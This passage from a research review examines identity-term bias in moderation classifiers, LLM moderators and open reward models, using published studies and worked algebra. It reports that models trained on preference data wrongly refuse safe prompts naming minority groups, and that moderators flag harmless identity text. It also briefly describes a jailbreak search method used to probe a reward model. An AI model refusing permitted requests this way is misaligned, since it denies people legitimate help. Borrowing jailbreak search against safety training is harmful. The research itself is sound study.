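Perspective's good result on Civil Comments may partly reflect familiarity with the dataset, which Jigsaw published. On ToxiGen, it flagged almost no harmless statements but missed three quarters of the abuse. Google's service had the opposite problem. Given 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, 200 of them harmless, it flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

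Reliance on group names can cause both false positives and false negatives in the same classifier. If "Black" counts as evidence of abuse, harmless sentences containing the word score too high. A sentence that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin may score too low, because it contains neither a group name nor a slur. A site can't fix both errors by adjusting the threshold, since lowering it to catch the second sentence would flag even more of the harmless ones.

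Two further tests support this account. In one, Hartmann and colleagues swapped minority terms for majority ones in real posts and in the template sentences of the 2018 Wikipedia study. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmless sentences with "gay" scored an average of 0.24 higher than the same sentences with the majority term. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than "white". The researchers suspect that the services were trained on too few abusive examples about Latino and Asian people, which would also explain why the services often missed attacks on these groups.

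In the other test, the team masked words in different combinations to estimate how much each contributed to a wrong score, then read about 2,000 errors. A group name in a neutral sentence accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's and 15% of OpenAI's, but only 6% of Perspective's. Reclaimed terms accounted for at most 10% of any service's false positives. Other false positives came from accounts of discrimination, replies to hateful posts and plain descriptions of a group. Of the hateful posts that the services missed, between 19% and 28% were hateful only by implication.

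Guardrails for chatbots sort text into categories such as violence, self-harm and hate, so errors about different groups can appear under different labels. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) found that five moderation services wrongly flagged text about identity more often than other text. The services tended to flag text about disability under self-harm or health, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. A developer who checked only the "hate" category would miss many of the errors about disability.

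### Language models as moderators

A general language model used as a moderator was trained on far more ordinary text about gay people and Muslims than any classifier trained on comments, so it should depend less on single words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined why such models flag harmless comments. Offensive words raised the error rate for all eleven models tested, but about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained no offensive word.

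The team suspected that models supply a context when a comment lacks one. They took short comments that a model had wrongly flagged, such as "Can you read?", and asked the model to imagine who wrote each one and in what situation. They did the same with harmless comments the model had passed, then measured whether each imagined scene was closer in meaning to a given topic than the comment itself was. The scenes for wrongly flagged comments shifted more toward political topics than those for the harmless comments. The differences for racial topics were much smaller, and for "black" the difference was close to zero in all three models.

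Wang and colleagues stress that an imagined scene isn't necessarily the reason for a verdict. To test whether context directly affects verdicts, they put a phrase such as "In a discussion about politics" in front of 5,000 harmless comments. Compared with a neutral phrase, this raised the false positive rate by 0.3 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A phrase about Republicans had the largest effect, 1.2 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These shifts are small, and the models are old. The experiment shows that context can change a verdict, but it doesn't test identity-term bias, because none of the phrases named a racial, religious or sexual minority.

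Systems can also disagree about the same sentence. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including general language models, dedicated moderation services and Perspective, on sentences that combined a group with a hateful phrase. According to a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about groups defined by race, gender and sexual orientation than about those defined by education, class or personal interests. Developers have probably paid most attention to the first set of groups. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, because systems trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

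### Would a written policy help?

Some newer moderation models take the rules as part of their input. Llama-Guard takes a list of forbidden categories, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy that the developer writes. In principle, a developer could write that a group's name is never a violation in itself, or that a forum for gay men allows the f-slur between friends, and could change the rule without retraining the model. Developers of a classifier that doesn't take written rules have to teach it the same rule through thousands of examples.

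*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompts are too unreliable to govern moderation on their own. The developer's policy is only one layer of instructions, and the company that built the model may have set others that take priority. A community that rewrites its rules so that a model can apply them may also end up with rules that suit the model better than the community's members. This is a position paper without measurements, so it gives no error rates.

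Giving a model a rule evidently doesn't ensure that it applies the rule evenly. In the available experiments, the fairness instruction for Qwen3-4B reduced one disparity but widened another, and HateCheck's definition of hate speech didn't close the gap that Wang and Song found for attacks on women.

Unlike many older classifiers, the models that Wang and Song tested treated groups similarly on harmless sentences, but this may come from better general language ability rather than the policy. None of these studies separates the two. A direct test would give a trained classifier and a model with a written policy the same harmless counterfactual pairs, then rerun the second model without the policy. Until someone does this, developers have good reason to prefer a capable language model to an older classifier for text about minorities, but little evidence that a better policy will remove the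 remaining errors.

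## Ten open reward models scored on every word in their vocabulary

Reward models act earlier than guardrails, because their scores shape what a chatbot learns to write. By early 2025 no major AI lab had openly released a reward model, but academics and smaller developers had, and Christian and colleagues tested ten of theirs. On a question that had nothing to do with any group, some of the models scored minority groups' names lower than almost every other answer.

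### One question and every possible answer

The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the complete reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a bit of computer code or an emoji. Models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

Scoring the whole vocabulary reveals badly scored names that nobody thought to test, because they rank near the bottom. The 2018 Wikipedia study could find bias only in the terms on its list. Scoring single tokens misses names that take more than one, such as "Black people", and scoring every two-token reply would take about 65 billion runs for each Gemma-based model.

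The ten models came from RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Nine were in its top 20 in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked 2-billion-parameter model. Their highest-scoring answers were mostly sensible, such as "love", "life" and "freedom". One model scored "sonder" above "hope". "Sonder" is a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

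### How low the group names scored

The two clearest cases come from small models by the same developer, here shortened to GRM-Gemma-2B and GRM-Llama-3B.

| Model | Reply | Score | Average score | Standard deviation | Tokens with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | "blacks" | −9.25 | −5.28 | 1.40 | 20 of about 256,000 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | "homosexuals" | −11.31 | −6.78 | 1.61 | 1 of about 128,000 |

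The one token that scored below "homosexuals" was a fragment of code. Each reward model has its own scale, so the two scores can't be compared directly. Dividing each word's distance from the average by the standard deviation puts them on a common scale:

$$\frac{-9.25-(-5.28)}{1.40} \approx -2.8, \qquad \frac{-11.31-(-6.78)}{1.61} \approx -2.8$$

Both words score about 2.8 standard deviations below their model's average. This is approximate because the means and variances that Christian and colleagues report cover only the tokens Gemma and Llama share.

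The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply. In GRM-Gemma-2B, "blacks" scored 3.97 points below the average token, so the predicted probability that people will prefer a reply with the average score is 98%. Many of the tokens near the average are word fragments or code. The f-word scored −9.50 in the same model, a quarter of a point below "blacks", so the predicted probability that people will choose "blacks" over the slur is just 56%.

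The exact ranks are less informative than they seem because the lowest scores are bunched together. The distribution has a long upper tail and a short lower one. If it were normal, nearly 600 of the 256,000 tokens would score lower than "blacks", but only 20 did. In GRM-Gemma-2B, the lowest 22 tokens are within 0.375 points of each other. One of them, "pathologist", has exactly the same score as "blacks", which is unlikely to reflect a dislike of pathologists among people who rate chatbots.

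The pattern also does not appear in every model. For the other eight models, the 20 lowest-scoring answers to this question include no plain name of a racial, religious or sexual group. They are mostly profanity, code, and words for violence and sexual abuse, with some oddities such as "semesters" and "airlines". One model's list, however, contains the fragment "Lesb", "Democrats" and "Republicans".

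### "Black people" in a human ranking

A low score might be reasonable, because a group's name is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Many people also find "blacks" and "homosexuals" dismissive as nouns, so raters may have marked down replies that used them. To see how far the models differ from human judgement, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors answer "Which do you rank higher?" about pairs of items from Wikipedia. The site ranks the items from these votes using the Elo system, which is also used to rate chess players. By January 2025 it had 1.8 million votes from 12,515 users on about 7,500 items.

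The researchers had the reward models score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" This wording allows answers of several words, so the researchers could include the neutral phrase "Black people".

| Item | Human rank | Average rank across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
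| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 96 | 1,353 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

The users placed "Black people" in the top 3% of the list, while the models on average placed it in the bottom 13%. That average isn't the result of one or two extreme models, because at least eight of the ten put the phrase in the bottom half. If three had ranked it in the top half, the average rank could not have exceeded about 6,400, even with the other seven placing it last. This is broader evidence than the single-token lists, where only one model ranked "blacks" so close to the bottom.

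But the models disagree with these users about many things. The average rank correlation between a model and the users was 0.29 (Kendall's tau), so they put about 65% of pairs of items in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Two models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs. The models gave most of their top places to feelings and ideals such as "Unconditional love". The users ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. "Electronics" fell by almost 3,900 places, so a large drop isn't necessarily a sign of prejudice.

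The users aren't a representative sample, and the site showed them pictures that the models never saw. A vote for "Black people" over "Sliced bread" may also express respect for people in general. "White people" would be the obvious comparison, but Christian and colleagues don't discuss its rank. If the models ranked it as low as "Black people", the result would reflect a general penalty on ranking races. If they ranked it near where the users did, the low rank of "Black people" would be much more worrying.

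### "Jews" as the greatest and the worst thing

There are too many longer replies to score them all, so Christian and colleagues searched for low-scoring ones on GRM-Gemma-2B with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method other researchers invented to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts from a meaningless reply such as "x x" and repeatedly swaps one token for another, using the reward model's gradients to find swaps that are likely to lower the score.

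The search for a low-scoring two-token reply ended with "pgfplots Jews" (−11.16) for the question about the greatest thing, and with "autogui Jews" (−11.92) for the question about the worst thing ever. The first word in each reply is all or part of a software package's name. Code alone can score just as badly, and the three-token search for the greatest thing ended on pure code at −12.59. The method also finds only one low-scoring reply among billions, and which one it finds depends partly on luck. When the question asked for the "best" thing ever, which means much the same as the "greatest", the search ended on a phrase about sexual violence instead.

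The low score for "Jews" on both questions fits avoidance better than antisemitism. Avoidance would mean that the model penalises a reply for naming the group, whatever the question. If the model had simply learned that Jews are bad, "Jews" should score well as an answer to the question about the *worst* thing, as "despair" and "regret" do.

A little algebra separates the two possibilities. Let *a* stand for a word's associations, positive for a word like "love" and negative for one like "war", and let *p* be a penalty for mentioning the word at all. The scores for the best thing (B) and the worst thing (W) are then roughly

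$$B = a - p, \qquad W = -a - p, \qquad \text{so} \quad B - W = 2a, \quad B + W = -2p$$

Contempt for a group would give its name a very low difference, and avoidance would give it a very low sum. Christian and colleagues ranked the tokens shared by Gemma and Llama on both measures. For GRM-Gemma-2B, 14 of the 20 tokens with the lowest sums are words for ethnic, religious or sexual groups, and "Jews" has the lowest sum. No group name is among the 20 tokens with the lowest differences in any of the ten models. Those tokens are words like "war", "cancer" and "racism".

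This supports avoidance but doesn't rule out contempt. The penalty is probably larger for the "worst thing" question, since calling Jews the worst thing ever is hateful and a good reward model should penalize it heavily. That extra penalty lowers W and raises the difference, so it could hide some negative associations. Avoidance can also do harm, because a chatbot that learned to avoid the word would be less useful to someone asking about Jewish history. Christian and colleagues worry about this linguistic erasure.

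### Majority groups near the bottom

If the models penalize group names in general, the names of majority groups should score badly too. The lists of lowest sums offer partial evidence on this. This table shows the group names among the 20 lowest sums for the five models where at least one plainly appears.

| Model | Minority or marginalised groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | Jews, Africans, jewish, Asians, blacks, Hispanics, Palestinians, Blacks, gays, homosexual, Arabs | whites, Whites, Germans |
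| GRM-Llama-3B | homosexual, gays, lesbians, lesbian, Lesbian, Muslims, Mexicans, Jews | Republicans |
| QRM-Gemma-27B | Palestinian, Aboriginal, Africans, Tibetan, Arabs, Syrian, autistic, blacks | none |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B (v0.2) | minorities, blacks, minority | Caucasian |
| URM-Llama-8B | homosexual | none |

In GRM-Gemma-2B, "whites" has a lower sum than "gays" or "Arabs". This model seems to penalise words for race and ethnicity generally, though the words with the lowest sums all refer to minorities. Words for gay people and lesbians, by contrast, dominate GRM-Llama-3B's list, and the only name on it that isn't for a minority is for a political party's supporters.

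"Christians" and "men" appear in none of the lists. That suggests an imbalance, but a list of 20 can't show how large it is, because "Christians" could rank 21st or in the top half. Christian and colleagues published all the scores, so anyone could compare "Muslims" with "Christians" in all ten models. An ordinary plural such as "teachers" would be a useful control, because it is just as odd an answer to the question.

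The low scores may also reflect how rare the words are. In eight of the ten models, more common words tended to score higher on the "greatest" question, and in five this remained true after controlling for how positive or negative each word was. But rarity alone doesn't put a word at the bottom. "Homosexuals" and "sonder" are both rarer than "love", yet "sonder" is one of the highest-scoring tokens in GRM-Gemma-2B.

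### How preference pairs could produce a low score

Christian and colleagues think the low scores likely come from the preference pairs, in which group names may appear mostly in unsafe or rejected replies. The Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert describes as the basis of the most common kind of reward model, can be used to work out how strong this effect could be.

Take again the simplified reward model that adds up a weight for each word, and only pairs whose two replies are alike except that one may contain a certain group name, with weight *w*. A pair with the name in both replies or in neither teaches the model nothing about it, because *w* cancels out. That leaves the pairs where only the chosen reply has the name, *C* in number, and those where only the rejected reply has it, *R* in number. The chosen reply leads by *w* in the first kind and by −*w* in the second, so the total loss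 is

$$\text{loss}(w) = -C\log\sigma(w) - R\log\sigma(-w)$$

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

$$-C\big(1-\sigma(w)\big) + R\,\sigma(w) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma(w) = \frac{C}{C+R} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \ln\frac{C}{R}$$

If the name appears 10 times in only the chosen reply and 40 times in only the rejected reply, its weight is ln(10/40), or −1.39. The model then gives a reply with the name an 80% chance of losing to the same reply without it, which matches the data. If the counts were 0 and 40, the formula would give minus infinity. In practice, training stops long before the weight gets that low, but a name that appears in only the chosen reply very few times can still end up with an extreme weight.

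Refusals could produce such counts even if every rater chose well. For example, there might be 100 pairs about a group. In 40 of them, the user asked for something insulting, the rejected reply complied and named the group, and the chosen reply was "I can't help with that." In another 10, the user asked a genuine question, and the chosen reply answered it while the rejected one avoided the subject. Both replies name the group in the remaining 50. The counts are again 10 and 40, so the name gets a weight of −1.39, although no rater objected to the name.

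The weight depends heavily on how the refusals are worded. If half of them had said "I won't make jokes about Muslims", those 20 pairs would have the name in both replies and drop out of the calculation, and the weight would be ln(10/20), or −0.69. Alternatively, developers could bring the weight to zero by adding 30 pairs to the original data in which only the better reply names the group. Dixon and colleagues used the same idea when they added harmless passages to the Wikipedia comments.

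Refusals may also explain why minority names fare worse than majority ones. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how often chatbots refuse harmful requests about different groups, and found that they tended to refuse more often for marginalised groups such as transgender people. Every model complied most often with requests about heterosexuals, and requests about Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least often refused. If the chatbots that write candidate replies behave this way, the pairs will contain more refusals that leave out the group's name for "transgender" than for "heterosexual".

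Real pairs always differ in more than the name. A refusal and a cruel joke share almost no words, so the model can learn to penalise the insults instead. If the rest of the text already puts the chosen reply 3 points ahead in every pair, the same counts of 10 and 40 give the name a best weight of −0.73 instead of −1.39. The weight stays negative because the name still helps predict which reply people chose.

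"Blacks" scored 3.97 points below the average token in GRM-Gemma-2B. By the formula, to produce that gap by itself, the word would need to appear in only the rejected reply about 53 times for every time it appeared in only the chosen one. For "homosexuals" in GRM-Llama-3B, the ratio would be 93 to 1. These ratios are only a rough guide, because real reward models don't add up word weights and a one-word reply is very unlike the text they learned from. But they suggest that refusals alone are unlikely to account for such low scores. Some of the penalty could come from related words, as it may have for "bisexual" in the Wikipedia study. If raters consistently rejected replies containing the n-word, a model that represents "blacks" similarly would give that word a lower score too.

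GRM-Gemma-2B and GRM-Llama-3B learned from the same preference data, as Christian and colleagues note in their 2026 follow-up on what reward models inherit from the language models they are built on. Yet "blacks" scores near the bottom in one model and "homosexuals" in the other. The shared data may explain why group names score badly at all, but something else must influence which names score worst.

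### Audits of the Helpful and Harmless data

Christian and colleagues did not count group names in any training data, and they say that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a reward model's behaviour to particular choices by its developer. The closest evidence comes from audits of the Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection of preference pairs from Anthropic used to train more than 200 models. It isn't clear how much of that dataset was used to train these ten reward models.

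In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) searched this dataset for 50 identity terms from the 2018 Wikipedia study. About 73% of the data is a "helpful" part, in which crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more useful reply. In the rest, the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something harmful and marked the more harmful of two replies. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part, and "American", "old" and "young" in the helpful part.

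This confirms that people mentioned some groups mostly when they were trying to cause trouble. But the counts cover terms in the prompts, not the replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so a name in the prompt cancels out in the simple model. The counts show that the conditions for the refusal effect exist, but they don't give *C* and *R*.

The audit also examined the preferred replies. The researchers read 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen replies in the harmless part and sorted them into three groups:

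| Chosen reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Refuses, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Fails to answer (nonsense, misunderstanding, a repeated question) | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

Clear refusals are therefore much rarer than the account above assumes. Failed answers such as "I'm sorry, I don't understand" could have a similar effect because they don't name the group either, although a reply that repeats the question would name it. When both replies are harmful, both may well contain the name, and then the model learns nothing about it from the pair. The shares are approximate because only one person judged each reply, but they make it hard to guess what the missing counts would show.

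To test the effect of the names, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. They trained each model once on the full dataset and once without the pairs whose prompts contained any of the 50 terms. They then measured how often each version refused prompts from XSTest, a public set of safe prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them.

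| Language model | Safe requests refused, full data | Safe requests refused, terms removed | Unsafe requests refused, full data | Unsafe requests refused, terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Removing the terms reduced wrongful refusals in two of the three models. It also made all three less likely to refuse unsafe requests, so part of the change may come from having fewer examples of refusal. Dixon and colleagues used random passages to control for this kind of problem. The equivalent control here would be a model trained after removing the same number of harmless-part pairs at random, but the study didn't include one.

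The researchers put each of the 50 terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 model with the full data refused 92% of the safe prompts that contained "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". Without the identity-term pairs, refusals fell for almost every term. This chatbot evidently learned from the preference data to treat certain names in a question as a warning sign. Christian and colleagues instead observed a penalty for a name in the *answer*, but the identity-term pairs could cause both effects.

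*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) measured what a reward model learns from this dataset. It used GPT-4 Turbo to label the chosen and rejected texts in all 160,800 pairs for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, then estimated how much each feature changed a reward model's score before and after training on these pairs. With other features equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before training and 2.09 points higher after it. A reward model can therefore learn a strong preference for harmlessness from this data, which could lower the score of anything that resembles harm, including a group name that often appears alongside it.

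*The Root Shapes the Fruit* (Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on preferences makes language models portray transgender and nonbinary people more negatively. Models trained on three preference datasets, including Helpful and Harmless, continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table gives the difference in the share of negative continuations, in percentage points, between gender-diverse people and men and women.

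| Language model | Before any training on preferences | After training on pairs only | After example replies, then pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

If the pairs consistently taught models to devalue these groups, the gap should grow in the middle column. It shrank in both Pythia models, barely changed in Llama 7B and grew only in Llama 13B. Most of the increases came in the usual first step, when developers train the model on example replies. The measure is also imperfect, because a negative portrayal isn't always hostile. One continuation that the classifier rated negative describes a bigender person who is afraid of being fired if her bosses find out. The story is about discrimination, so the negative rating may reflect identity-term bias in the classifier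 itself.

None of these audits reports how often each group name appears in only the chosen or only the rejected reply. The Helpful and Harmless data are public, so a short program could count these cases for "Muslim", "gay" and "Black", and for "Christian", "straight" and "white" as a comparison. Counts for rare terms may be too small to establish a preference. A term that appeared in only the chosen reply 4 times and in only the rejected one 8 times would have a weight of −0.69 with a standard error of about 0.6, so the true preference could easily be neutral. Training one reward model on the original pairs and another on pairs with balanced counts would show whether any imbalance causes the low scores.

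## Testing reward models with added statements of identity

Reward models normally score whole replies, so a low score for the single word "blacks" may not show how a model scores ordinary text. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the start of full replies from public preference data and checked whether the model's preferences changed.

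### Win rates and accuracy

The reward models in this study take a question and two replies, A and B, as input. The researchers scored the text once with A first and once with B first, and counted the model as preferring A if the score was higher with A first. Let M(q, A, B) be 1 if the model prefers A to B as an answer to question q, and 0 otherwise.

The first measure, win-rate deviation, compares a reply with itself. One copy starts with statement s and the other with statement t:

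$$\omega(s,t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(q_i,\; s+a_i,\; t+a_i) - 0.5$$

The sum covers all N combinations of a question q and a reply a in the data, and ω is zero if each statement wins half the time.

The second measure, accuracy deviation, uses two different replies, where b is the one people preferred and c is the other:

$$\text{acc}(s,t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M(q_i,\; s+b_i,\; t+c_i), \qquad \alpha(s,t) = \text{acc}(s,t) - \text{acc}(\text{none},\text{none})$$

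If α is −0.10, the statements made the model agree with people on 10 fewer pairs in every hundred.

In one case, Kumar and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on pairs of replies from Reddit's legal advice forum, counting the reply with more upvotes as the better one. Without any added statements of identity, the model scored the reply with more upvotes higher in 79% of pairs. The table shows the results when only one reply in each pair had a statement.

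| Statement | Chosen over the same reply without it | Change in accuracy, statement on the worse reply | Change in accuracy, statement on the better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | 98.8% | −18.0 points | +9.0 points |
| "I am a man." | 93.0% | −3.7 points | +1.6 points |
| "I am black." | 99.4% | −15.2 points | +8.0 points |
| "I am hispanic." | 94.7% | −11.6 points | +7.3 points |
| "I am white." | 90.6% | −4.7 points | +0.8 points |

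For "I am a woman.", ω is 0.488, so the model chose the version with the statement in 98.8% of cases. Adding the statement to the worse reply reduced accuracy from 79% to 61%, a net loss of almost a quarter of the pairs that the model had ranked correctly.

A statement can have a high win rate but a small effect. "I am a man." won 93% of the time against no statement but changed accuracy by less than four points. If a statement adds a tiny amount to every score, a reply with it will always beat an otherwise identical reply without it, but the added amount will rarely outweigh a real difference in quality. Accuracy deviation measures the size of the effect relative to the differences between actual replies.

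Comparisons between a reply with a statement and one without are also hard to interpret, because the added sentence makes the reply longer and more personal. The study didn't control for this with a neutral statement such as "I am a teacher." Comparisons between two groups are better evidence of identity-term bias. On identical replies, the legal advice model chose "woman" over "man" about 90% of the time and "black" over "white" 79% of the time. When both replies had the same statement, accuracy changed by less than half a point. On a forum about human resources, adding "I am a man." to the better reply and "I am a woman." to the worse one reduced accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

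### Opposite directions on Reddit and Anthropic data

These models gave higher scores to statements of minority identity, which is the opposite of identity-term devaluation. The direction was the same on all four Reddit forums that Kumar and colleagues tested. Every model they analysed scored "woman" above both "man" and no statement. For race, the usual order from highest to lowest was "black", "hispanic", "white" and then no statement, though this varied more between models.

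The study doesn't explain this ranking. Readers of an advice forum may upvote people who mention relevant experience, and a reward model trained on those votes could learn to favour any sentence that begins "I am". That would explain why text with no added statement ranked last, but not why "black" ranked above "white".

Models trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data ranked the statements differently. They scored no statement above "woman", and "woman" at least as high as "man". For race, no statement and "white" scored about equally at the top, followed by "hispanic" and then "black". Chatbots wrote the replies in this dataset, so Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human self-description looks unnatural there. This could explain the preference for no statement, but not why "black" scored below "white". That gap is identity-term devaluation, although the results for race were noisy.

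Adding statements of identity changed accuracy by around 10 points on average across the full dataset, but the effect was much weaker in the harmlessness part. If refusals of hateful requests were the main cause, the effect should have been strongest there. This counts against blaming harmlessness training alone for the low scores of group names.

The test doesn't rule out a contribution from harmlessness training. A rejected reply that contains a cruel joke about Black people is unlikely to begin with "I am black," so a reward model could learn to penalize group names as a topic but apply little of that penalty to first-person statements. The test also covered only gender and race, so it provides no evidence about "gay", "Muslim" or "Jewish".

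Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that the direction of bias can differ within a single model. They tested 27 models, mostly reward models, on pairs of sentences in which one continuation fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The leading reward models tended to prefer the continuation that contradicted the stereotype for race and religion, but the stereotypical one for gender and occupation. These preferences cancelled out, so the average over all four categories was near zero.

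Among the 24 models with published RewardBench leaderboard scores, those with higher scores tended to avoid racial stereotypes more (a correlation of 0.56) and religious ones more (0.52, from only 78 pairs of sentences), but gender stereotypes less (−0.37). Developers have presumably worked harder on race and religion. Someone who picks a reward model from the top of the leaderboard can't assume that it is less biased about gender.

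### Preference data or base model?

To find out where the bias came from, Kumar and colleagues also tested the language models before any training on preferences. They showed each model a question and two copies of a reply, each with a different statement of identity added, and asked which was better. The base models differed in their preferences. Google's Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", for example, and Falcon-7B had the opposite preference. After training on the Reddit data, the models all favoured "woman" and "black". The researchers concluded that the bias comes mainly from the preference data.

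In January 2026, Christian and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with this. Their Llama and Gemma reward models ranked words about agency (such as "success") and communion (such as "friends") differently, even after training on identical pairs. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps to track the difference. The gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing.

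More training data reduced the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The researchers trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and the gap had largely closed at roughly 100,000. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. In the published GRM family, which includes two of the models with very low scores for group names, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs. The GRM training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, so it may also preserve more of its leanings.

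Both findings can be right, because one is about the direction of a preference and the other is about differences between models. Suppose a reward model's preference for a feature is the sum of what it inherits from the base model and what it learns from the data. If one base model starts at −1 and another at +1, and the data add 3 to both, the trained models end up at 2 and 4. They now agree in direction, as the models trained on Reddit data did, but they keep their initial difference of 2, which corresponds to the initial difference between the Llama and Gemma versions.

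The results from the legal advice forum are consistent with this. All seven base models produced biased reward models, with an average win-rate deviation for gender statements that ranged from 0.36 for Falcon-7B to 0.48 for Flan-T5-Large, out of a maximum of 0.5. The effect of the data will also depend on the feature. Forum votes may contain a strong signal about personal statements and a weak one about "love" and "freedom", in which case the base model would matter more for those two words. Neither study measured this.

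Christian and colleagues studied words for agency and communion, not group names, so their results don't show that a low score for "blacks" or "homosexuals" is inherited from the base model. Other researchers could test this by scoring group names with each of the copies saved during training, which are public. The base model would be the more likely source if the names scored low in the first copies and then rose, and the preference data would be more likely if they started near the middle and then sank.

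### Adding random statements to the training data

Kumar and colleagues tried to remove the bias by augmenting the training data. Other researchers had used a similar method for toxicity classifiers, swapping group names. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each preference pair, put a randomly chosen identity statement (or none) in front of each reply, and kept the original label. In the copies, "I am a woman." appears about equally often on better and worse replies, so it no longer helps the model predict which reply people chose.

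Keeping the label assumes that the statement never changes which reply people would prefer. This assumption is reasonable for most legal questions, but less so for a question such as "What is it like to be the only Black employee in an office?", where the writer's identity is relevant to the answer.

The team tested the method on Llama 2 7B. The changes in accuracy became much smaller, and preferences between groups fell close to zero. The benefit partly carried over to statements the model had not seen in training. A model trained with gender statements was less affected by race statements than an ordinary reward model was, and vice versa, though training on the same kind of statement used in the test worked better. All the statements had the form "I am ...", so the test doesn't show whether the benefit would extend to a reply in which a man mentions his husband.

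Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same, so the main drawback was having to train on several times as much data. But the augmented models also clearly preferred replies with no statement of identity. Kumar and colleagues see this as a sign that the models had learned to recognise irrelevant information. It also means that a reply would score lower for mentioning its writer's identity, whichever group that was. Adding statements at random shouldn't teach this preference, because better and worse replies were equally likely to have no statement. Kumar and colleagues don't identify the cause.

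### Dialect and opinions

Reward models can also disadvantage a group without any statement of identity. *Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models on preference pairs that rule-based software had translated from mainstream English into African American Language. The models matched human preferences 4 percentage points less often on average on the translated pairs than on the originals, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one pair, about a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the reply that gave the PIN higher in the translation.

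All 17 models also scored the translated replies lower, even when the question was in the same dialect. Some of the drop may be a penalty for awkward text, because the translation software follows fixed rules and people rated part of its output as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs with human translations, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general bias against the dialect. It is also unclear whether chatbots should reply in the dialect. The paper cites a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

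*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the opinions of 60 demographic groups in American surveys. The models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with strong political views. The ranking of groups was fairly similar across models. Stating a group's identity in the prompt barely improved the match with that group's opinions.

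These results need some caution because Elle turned reward scores into percentages for each survey answer. If a model gives all the answers similar scores, the percentages are nearly even and best match a group whose members disagree. This could make several models appear to favour the same groups even if the models have no preferences in common. Most of the data also date from 2024. A poor match with a group's opinions is also a different problem from a low score for its name.

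### What reaches the finished chatbot

Researchers could test for linguistic erasure directly by training a chatbot with a reward model that gives a group's name a low score, then counting how often the chatbot uses the name. None of the studies discussed here did this, but three tested related effects on finished models.

Ovalle and colleagues, who found that training on preferences could either widen or narrow the gap in negative portrayals of transgender and nonbinary people, also examined what the models had learned to reward. Their models trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In that case, a text's implicit reward is how much the training raised its probability:

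$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

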